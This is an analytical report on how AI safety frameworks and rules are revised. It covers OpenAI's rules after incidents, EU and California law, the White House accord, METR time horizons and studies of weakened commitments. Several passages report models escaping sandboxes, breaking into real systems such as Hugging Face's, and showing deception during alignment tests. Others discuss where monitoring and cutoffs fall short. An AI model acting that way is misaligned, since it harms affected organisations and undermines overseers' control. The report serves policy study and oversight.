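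On 28 September, during the pause, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

In this case, a test led OpenAI to act before release, whereas the two pauses followed incidents. The case also suggests that OpenAI's alignment standards can stop a product. Version 2 has no threshold for deception alone. It treats deceiving overseers as a research category, which adds to the safeguards that a High or Critical model needs.

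### Safety cases and reviews between stages

Also on 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. In a safety case, a company might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training, and support this with the network's design, the results of attempts to break out, and records from earlier runs. A checklist might only ask whether the company had cut the model's internet connection. The company would also state its assumptions in the safety case, for instance that the model is no better at finding flaws than the models that tested the network. If a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model in training) turned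 out to be better, the argument would no longer hold and the company would have to redo it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already urged companies to produce and share such arguments, and governments to support outside reviewers. Version 2 asked for something similar before release, in its reports on safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that structured safety documentation be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The argument would then be required during training, when both 2026 incidents occurred.

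OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The company is unlikely to have solved that problem by the time it included safety cases among its rules 51 days later. An incomplete safety case still helps, because a reviewer can see which claim has the weakest support.

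The November rules also require a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. The risks change at each step. A coding model in research should have access only to a sealed environment. Once staff use it, it may be able to reach the company's code and internal systems, and after release millions of people outside the company can try to misuse it. Version 2 focused on release, although it already required some safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities.

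OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is much faster than the half hour staff had in August to judge an alert, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order, so the fast cutoff doesn't help if monitoring misses the behaviour.

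### Rules outside the framework

These changes seem to have altered OpenAI's procedures but not its Preparedness Framework. In August, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it appears not to have published a version 3 by early December. OpenAI had also promised to review the text at least once a year. It may have done so by April 2026, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach and announced no changes to it.

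OpenAI can describe new rules quickly in posts, before it has settled every definition. But posts have no version numbers, and OpenAI can drop a rule in a later post without recording the change. The Frontier Governance Framework, however, requires OpenAI to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update. OpenAI has made no such promise for the Preparedness Framework, which contains its own rules for the most dangerous models.

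Outsiders had little visible part in writing the new rules. OpenAI thanked external researchers and industry peers for contributing to version 2 but did not publish a draft for comment. In August 2026 it said only that it intended to involve outside organisations. OpenAI has revised its own rules repeatedly but not very openly. In October it urged governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to develop AI policy "openly and repeatedly" and to strengthen rules as they learn from experience.

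### Revising after a failure

Incidents made OpenAI act quickly. It announced detailed monitoring rules eleven days after it first disclosed its concern about Astra, and it could make them specific because it knew what had gone wrong. Incidents also make the expense easier to justify. A manager who proposed a 20% increase in computing costs in early 2026 would have had to argue from a hypothetical danger, but by August the danger had been documented.

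OpenAI had described the danger well before the Hugging Face breach, but had not required the right safeguards early enough in a model's development. In version 2, it warned that a model able to get past sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring could compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks", and it listed limited internet access and automated monitoring as possible safeguards. The beta included a worked example in which staff forecast critical cyber risk six months ahead and the company stops training until it has safeguards.

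The September incident shows how hard it is to fix even a known weakness. It led to a second pause only 33 days after OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet. In August, the company was still moving many research jobs to more secure environments, so the new controls may not have reached the September model in time. If the model was already running under them, they were inadequate.

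OpenAI's November rules protect best against a model that breaks out of its sandbox during training. They would protect less against a model that stays inside its sandbox and gives a scientist subtly wrong advice, or one that helps a customer design a weapon through ordinary conversation. Safety cases are the exception because a company can write one about any kind of harm, so they will probably stay useful longer than the 35-second switch, as long as OpenAI does not write them only about the last failure.

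A company also cannot learn from incidents it has not discovered. The August post does not mention the June breach of the data portal linked to Australia's Medicare, perhaps because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Disclosure by one company can help others discover their own incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

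### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare the two versions of the framework and see that OpenAI reached Critical without the update it had expected to make first. They can also see whether a model is released on time and read the test results that OpenAI publishes with it. But they cannot confirm that a training run stopped, that monitoring covers every job it should, or that output stops within 35 seconds. Even the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a newspaper. Unless OpenAI publishes its safety cases, outsiders will not be able to judge the arguments in them.

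Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that some people are skeptical of AI companies' warnings. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's capabilities. Publicity alone is unlikely to explain the pauses, given their cost, but outsiders have only OpenAI's description of that cost.

Independent assessors may be able to check more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The announcement came two days before the new rules, so the assessors probably had little chance to shape them, but they could test whether the rules work. Auditors under the White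 House accord, or European regulators if they open the investigation they are reportedly planning, may eventually see as much as these assessors. How much the public learns will depend on what the assessors are allowed to publish, as the redactions to METR's findings at Anthropic showed.

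## Laws and agreements that require companies to update their frameworks

OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but nobody could enforce that promise. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to review a published safety framework every year and to explain important changes. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice accept a similar duty. The California law and the EU code determine when a company must review its framework and whom it must tell about changes, but the company still decides most of the content, such as where to set a capability threshold and which tests to run.

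Lawmakers have a good reason to divide the work this way. If a legislature had put the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models outgrew in a statute, it would have had to amend the law to replace them, whereas a company can replace them in weeks. The drawback is that the law then mostly enforces whatever the company chose to write.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to fulfil these duties.

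Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to have a framework and to assess it every 12 months, counting from the release of its model. The signatory must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate or its staff are not following it. A serious incident or a major change in how the company develops models can provide such grounds. The assessment covers the quality of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Anthropic's review of its policy's first year, which found late or incomplete tests, is a good example of assessing adherence.

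After an assessment, signatories make any necessary update without undue delay. They record the version number, date and reasons in a changelog, and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new text. They publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

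When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the duty to reassess after an incident probably applied to the framework the company maintains for European purposes, whatever the date of its next annual review. Outsiders would not necessarily know whether OpenAI carried out the reassessment, because the result goes to the AI Office.

The Code itself has a looser timetable. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes as appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge, but it sets no date. Reviews are expected at least every two years, which would make the first one due by summer 2027. This is slower than the yearly editions in China and Japan. But under the Code, each signatory's framework should also be at least state of the art, so once a safeguard becomes normal in the industry, the AI Office may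 come to expect it before anyone edits the Code.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in the Act that the Code covers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code has no penalties of its own, so these are for breaking the Act. But a signatory that skips its yearly assessment weakens its main evidence that it complies with the Act.

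### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The duty to maintain a framework applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that work with models trained using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

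California law requires the companies it covers to explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds, reduce risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased model weights and respond to serious incidents. Kilpatrick (2025) notes that they must also describe the "criteria and triggers" for updating the framework. A company could write, for example, that it will reconsider its rules on biological weapons whenever a model passes two of its three main tests. Singapore's IMDA gives similar advice to companies that run agents, but California's requirement is legally binding. California's law does not prevent a company from choosing a trigger as loose as "significant developments in AI".

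Large developers must review the framework at least once a year and update it as needed. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). Correcting a spelling mistake is clearly not material, and raising a threshold for dangerous capabilities almost certainly is. The length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material. In May 2025, Anthropic changed which insiders its security had to stop by amending only a footnote. The company's lawyers will make the first judgment, and the state's attorney general could later disagree.

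The 30 days begin when the company makes the change, so it can apply a looser rule for a month before telling the public. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, because the company has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which makes the company's promises legally binding. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists the maximum civil penalty as $1 million. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million a year, and it is trivial for the largest developers. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably do more damage than the fine, through lawsuits and lost customers.

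California does not require an outside auditor to check the quality of the yearly review. Early proposals in the 2025 session would have required third-party audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch", but Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the final law was narrower. The state relies more on people reading what companies publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's required public reports on new models with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators.

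The California law still appears to apply as passed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that lawyers suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach cited the law in September 2026 to argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. Some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, but Congress was still at an impasse that month.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The legislature would have to pass any change. Reviewing the definitions makes sense because they rely partly on training computation, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

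### One changed threshold under both regimes

Suppose a large developer has signed the European Code and sells its models in California. Its framework commits it to adding filters against biological weapons once novices with access to the model complete 20% more steps of a laboratory task than novices who have only a search engine. On Monday 1 March 2027, it raises this threshold to 40%, citing a new study in which smaller gains did not help anyone finish the task.

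| | European Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| By 8 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the full new text, with a version number, date and reasons | No duty yet |
| By 31 March 2027 | No further fixed deadline | Publish the new framework and a justification, assuming the change is material |
| What the public can read | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, apart from lawful redactions |
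| Next full review | Within 12 months of the last assessment, or sooner if there are grounds for one | Within a year of the last review |

The company can use the 40% figure from 1 March without anyone's approval. The AI Office would have the text about three weeks before the Californian deadline and could ask, for instance, whether the study had tested the company's latest model. It could also require stronger safeguards if it found the company was failing to reduce a systemic risk. Californian officials would have much less power over the figure itself, because the state lets the company choose its own threshold, but they could act if the company published late, gave no justification or ignored its new rule.

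Changing one threshold probably doesn't count as the yearly review, because the company has to review its whole framework. The company would have the same duties if it had lowered the threshold to 10%. Neither regime requires companies to give the public advance notice before loosening a rule, or provides a faster procedure for tightening one.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

SB 53 has no federal equivalent. President Trump opposes new AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, according to Duball. On 29 September 2026, the president signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

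Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call the accord the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the title of the signed document as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names evidently refer to the same short text, since the signatories and the four commitments are the same.

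Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that any problems get fixed.

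This voluntary text goes further than California's law on outside audits. But the auditor's task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company's monitoring works as intended even if the company designed it to catch only the most obvious attempts to escape from a test environment.

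The accord came without dates. The White House published a set on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

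LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls these deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one, so "agreed" would be a better word. OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to meet the deadline for auditors by using the outside assessors they already work with, while a company without any has had four weeks to find one.

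### How the accord changes

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards as models become more capable, but they set no interval and did not promise to publish the results. The accord also allows for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories did not agree on what would prompt this, such as a serious incident or a company's failure to hire an auditor.

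So far the government has added to the accord without reopening it. The president created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It then agreed on the deadlines with the companies, and the White House announced them 65 days after the signing. By comparison, NIST took 504 days to turn a White House instruction into a public draft.

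The additions are harder to follow than a new version would be. The White House published the deadlines through an account on X, and they do not appear in the signed document. It is also unclear whether anyone besides the government and the companies influenced them. The task force was supposed to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The December dates, however, came out of a meeting with the six companies.

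Outsiders know even less about the government's separate framework for reviewing frontier models, which it kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged the president to publish that framework and develop it transparently. While the framework stays secret, the administration can rewrite it without outsiders knowing.

### New pledges in place of revised ones

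Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but xAI had accepted voluntary commitments from the Biden administration in 2023. Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted them that July. The Verge reported in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* that another eight, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September.

The 2023 signatories promised to have people inside and outside their companies test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered largely the same issues. The commitments included no schedule for review. The White House never issued a second version, though a different president later sponsored a separate text.

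| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Testing of models before release | Assessment of the company's controls |
| Board of directors | No specific role | An independent committee oversees the work |
| Models that break into other systems | Tests cover models' cyber capabilities | Companies must ensure that it does not happen |
| Marking AI-generated content | Included | Not among the four commitments |

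The new line on break-ins responds to the incidents of 2026. The disappearance of content marking is harder to interpret. If Google stopped marking its generated images tomorrow, it could argue that the accord had superseded its old promise, and a critic could reply that no regulation had yet superseded it. A numbered revision, or a table like Australia's that matched old items to new ones, would probably have settled whether the promise still applied.

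Another set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in early December 2026. AI companies and others negotiated the ten principles for two months after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises policy conferences, drafted them. LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. It is unclear how far the principles bind the signatories, and LaCasse mentions no arrangement for reviewing the text.

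Principles this general will not go out of date soon, but they give a company little reason to change anything when its models improve, since it can claim that almost any safety policy keeps humans in control.

Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed at least three sets of pledges in a little over three years, none of them a revision of another. Political leaders and companies both have incentives to start afresh. A head of state gets more attention from a signing ceremony than from a revision of someone else's document, and a company that has neglected an old promise can make a new one without discussing the old one. A new text can also address a new danger quickly, as the accord did. But readers lose the record of what changed and why, which SB 53 requires companies to provide for their own frameworks.

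Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The signatories could produce such a standard through their regular meetings if they published what they agreed in numbered versions. If the meetings are private and produce no written record, the next administration will probably start again.

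### Better frameworks or vaguer ones

A company that must obey its own framework has a good reason to make fewer specific commitments in it. Suppose one developer promises to test its most capable model every 90 days and another promises to test "regularly, using appropriate methods". If both take 93 days, only the first has clearly broken its rule. If both decide that 180 days would be better, the first may also have to publish a justification for the change, while the second can leave its framework as it is. Under SB 53, a lapse like Anthropic's late round of tests could lead to a penalty if it broke a covered framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise removing specific testing deadlines.

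The law somewhat limits how vague a framework can be, because a large developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards. But describing an approach to thresholds is much easier than committing to a particular one. Europe has a stronger remedy. The AI Office can compare several companies' frameworks and use its powers under the AI Act against a provider whose framework is too vague to show that it is managing its risks. How well this works will depend on whether the office has enough specialists to challenge companies on the details.

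Some companies also set out their legal duties in documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025. This lets a company keep specific, ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without worrying that each one creates a legal risk. But OpenAI's promise of a changelog does not cover its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, so the company may not have to explain the changes that matter most.

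The compliance documents do have some substance, however. The European Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, which probably explains why OpenAI covered it in the Frontier Governance Framework after dropping persuasion from its main policy. This improvement came from a minimum requirement on what the framework must cover. An annual review requirement would not have produced it, because OpenAI could have reviewed its decision and kept it.

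On balance the update duties are worth having, mainly because they make it harder for companies to weaken a rule quietly. They would work better if California defined a material modification to include any change that lets a company release a model with fewer safeguards than before, and required companies to publish such changes before applying them. Frameworks should also have to include some minimum content, because otherwise those that contain very little are the easiest to keep up to date.

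There is not yet much evidence on how companies will respond. Companies that had a framework under California's law when it took effect must complete their first yearly review by about 1 January 2027. Anyone can then compare the old and new texts and count how many numbers, deadlines and named tests remain.

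## How far the frameworks keep pace

Singapore published a framework for AI agents 364 days after OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for tasks such as booking a table or ordering groceries. China took 599 days to cover agents in detail, although it revises its framework every September. The cases also differ in what starts a revision, who comments on it and who has to agree.

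| Publisher | Main trigger | Form of revision | Who commented | Who approves | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (IMDA) | A new type of system, then feedback | Companion frameworks, with new versions of them | Over 60 companies, agencies, an open online form | IMDA | 118 days (agentic framework) |
| United States (NIST) | White House instructions and new technology | Profiles, then a new version | Anyone, on published drafts | NIST, within White House instructions | 46.5 months, to a draft |
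| China (TC260) | The calendar | New version | Selected institutes and companies | TC260, guided by the internet regulator | 371 and 364 days |
| Japan (two ministries) | The fiscal year | New version | Expert groups and surveyed businesses | A council of experts and the ministries | About a year |
| OECD and G7 | A review deadline; answers that were hard to compare | New versions of the Principles and the questionnaire | Government delegates; companies that fill in the form | 38 governments for the Principles | Over four years, then six months (Principles); 475 days (questionnaire) |
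| Anthropic | Thresholds that its models were approaching, and problems in use | New version | No public draft | The board | 27 to 392 days |
| OpenAI | A flawed scoring method, then incidents | New version, then blog posts | Some outside researchers, no public draft | The chief executive or someone he designates | 484 days, and apparently no new version since |

Frameworks that need fewer people's agreement are not always updated faster. One executive can change OpenAI's framework, but the company has apparently revised it only once in three years. The OECD's 38 members agreed on two changes within six months because a deadline and a chance to influence other texts came close together.

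Only Singapore, Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their frameworks mainly because of what AI systems can now do or what happened when people used them, and the two companies' frameworks cover only severe risks. An ordinary business that uses an AI agent for purchasing therefore depends mostly on publishers that revise their frameworks for other reasons, such as the end of the fiscal year.

### Coverage lag for chatbots and agents

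Coverage lag is the time between a type of system coming into wide use and the arrival of specific guidance for it, so it depends on the start date chosen. For generative chatbots, the natural start date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agents have no such obvious date, so the table uses Operator's release on 23 January 2025, then repeats the calculation from 22 October 2024, when Anthropic released a public test version of "computer use", which lets a model control a mouse and keyboard.

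| Publisher | Chatbots: text counted | Lag in days | Agents: text counted | Lag from Operator | Lag from computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Generative AI framework | 547 | Agentic framework 1.0 | 364 | 457 |
| Japan | First edition of the guidelines | About 500 | Version 1.2 | 432 | 525 |
| OECD | Revised Principles | 520 | Questionnaire 2.0 | 490 | 583 |
| China | First edition of the framework | 649 | Version 3.0 | 599 | 692 |
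| United States | Generative AI Profile | 604 | Practices for incidents involving agents | About 634 | About 727 |

The response times don't clearly show that governments are learning to react faster, because the result depends on the start date used for agents. Four of the five publishers were quicker with agents than they had been with chatbots if the time is measured from the release of Operator. If it is measured from three months earlier, only Singapore was quicker, and if it is measured from before 24 July 2024, none of them was.

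A later starting date is just as defensible, because OpenAI at first offered Operator only to American subscribers on its most expensive plan. If agents came into wide use when OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, Singapore published a few days before that and Japan about two months after. The evidence that governments have become faster is therefore weak. The order in which they published, with Singapore 235 days ahead of China, is more reliable because it does not depend on the starting date.

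Some of the figures understate the lag. The OECD's questionnaire lists controls for agents but consists mostly of questions about what companies do, so it barely counts as guidance. The American figure is based on ten voluntary practices that NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released in October 2026 with part of the National Security Agency. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) explains that they are for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. A hospital that has bought an agent to schedule its operating theatres is not in that group, so it has waited longer for guidance. However, the American lag would be shorter if an earlier NIST text gave even a page of advice on agents.

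Counting to the final version also overstates the wait for companies willing to work from a draft. Singapore released a public draft of its generative AI framework after 412 days, more than four months before the final version. NIST released a public draft of its profile after 516 days, about three months before the final version.

The table omits Anthropic and OpenAI because their policies set rules based on what a model can do, whatever type of system it runs in. This is an advantage for a policy on severe risks, but it makes coverage lag hard to apply to these two companies.

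### Measuring the gap in doublings

Coverage lag gives a year in which AI barely changed the same weight as a year in which it changed enormously. A second measure accounts for the difference by using the time horizon. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, developed the time horizon to track the abilities of AI agents.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people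 between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months in its original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on METR's November update, gives a doubling time of four months. The table uses both figures because seven months suits the longer period and four suits recent models better. Dividing the gap between two versions by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, *n*, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2ⁿ over that gap.

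| Gap between versions | Months | Doublings (growth) at seven months | Doublings (growth) at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 1.0 to draft 2.0 | 46.5 | 6.6 (100-fold) | 11.6 (about 3,000-fold) |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 15.9 | 2.3 (5-fold) | 4.0 (16-fold) |
| OECD questionnaire, 1 to 2.0 | 15.6 | 2.2 (5-fold) | 3.9 (15-fold) |
| China, 2.0 to 3.0 | 12.0 | 1.7 (3-fold) | 3.0 (8-fold) |
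| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 9.4 | 1.3 (2.5-fold) | 2.3 (5-fold) |
| Singapore, agentic 1.0 to 1.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 (1.5-fold) | 1.0 (2-fold) |

A hundredfold increase turns a five-minute task into one of more than eight hours, which can change what advice is sensible. Suppose a framework tells a manager to check an agent's work before using it. The manager can redo work that would take a person five minutes and compare the results. But if the work would take a full day, the manager has to rely on samples, automatic tests or a second agent, and needs advice on how far to trust them.

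With yearly updates, as in China and Japan, the horizon roughly triples between editions if it doubles every seven months, and grows eightfold if it doubles every four. A careful drafter could perhaps allow for a tripling. At the faster rate, a publisher would have to revise every four months to keep growth between versions to a factor of two. That is about as often as Singapore revised in 2026, and more often than any large organisation would want to rewrite its internal policies.

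### What the doublings leave out

The count depends only on the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3, but that doesn't affect the count. Even small errors in the doubling time compound over a long gap, however. If the doubling time were 10% below or above seven months, NIST's factor of 100 would be about 165 or 65, respectively.

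Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of early 2023 had horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range, so NIST's first few doublings probably represent less progress than its last few.

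The tasks are also narrow. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because hiring depends heavily on judgment, a framework for hiring software may go out of date more slowly than one for coding agents.

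Counting doublings in the time horizon shows how much capabilities have changed since a framework was written, but the biggest omission is how much of the framework's text depends on that change. A hundredfold increase in the time horizon does not make NIST's 2023 text a hundred times more outdated. An organisation still needs to name someone responsible for each system, however long the tasks it can do. Detailed advice on how often a person should approve an agent's actions is much more sensitive to the time horizon. Readers still have to go through the text to find which sentences are affected.

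### What the revisions did

A revision can add coverage of something new, tighten or loosen a rule, or reword the text without changing its substance. Most of the government revisions added coverage, and in 2026 the additions were mainly about agents. Singapore's version 1.5 also tightened some advice, while the White House instructed NIST mostly to reword and delete text.

Governments rarely loosen voluntary frameworks, probably because they have little to gain from it. A business that finds IMDA's advice too strict can ignore it. Companies, however, are constrained by their own policies, and they revise them very differently.

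The best evidence on company frameworks comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. He then checked whether a reader would have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The table gives his counts for eight of the pairs.

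| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share that the company's account did not fully identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
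| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Whether the frameworks became stricter overall depends on which commitments matter most, but Zhu counts them all equally. A promise to hold back a dangerous model has the same weight in his figures as a promise to publish a summary of test results.

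*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the same tendency in a smaller comparison. xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the study, and some of the changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The study also notes that a company can weaken its public text while improving what it does internally, or the reverse. Some of the original commitments may also have been badly designed. Anthropic's commitment to test every three months, which it said led to rushed work, could be an example.

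### What readers learn about the changes

Zhu calls the share of changes that companies do not identify the "silent revision rate". The rate is 64% on his strict count, which treats a change as identified only if the company's account tells readers which commitment changed and in which direction. It is 30% on a lenient count, which accepts a general mention of the subject. On the strict count, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones.

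Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds for automated research less specific. The threshold had applied to a model that substantially accelerated progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The new text compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework shows that a company can explain a revision at length and still leave readers unsure what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits the company with extensive public reasoning about ending its unilateral promises to pause. Yet Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not fully identify 58 of the 86 significant changes. For example, it never mentioned that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The revision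 was Anthropic's largest, and the company did not publish a marked-up copy.

Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and nobody else checked the results by hand. When two other Claude models repeated part of the work, their results closely matched his on which commitments had changed and how, but less closely on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The finding that most changes to old commitments loosened them is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 64%.

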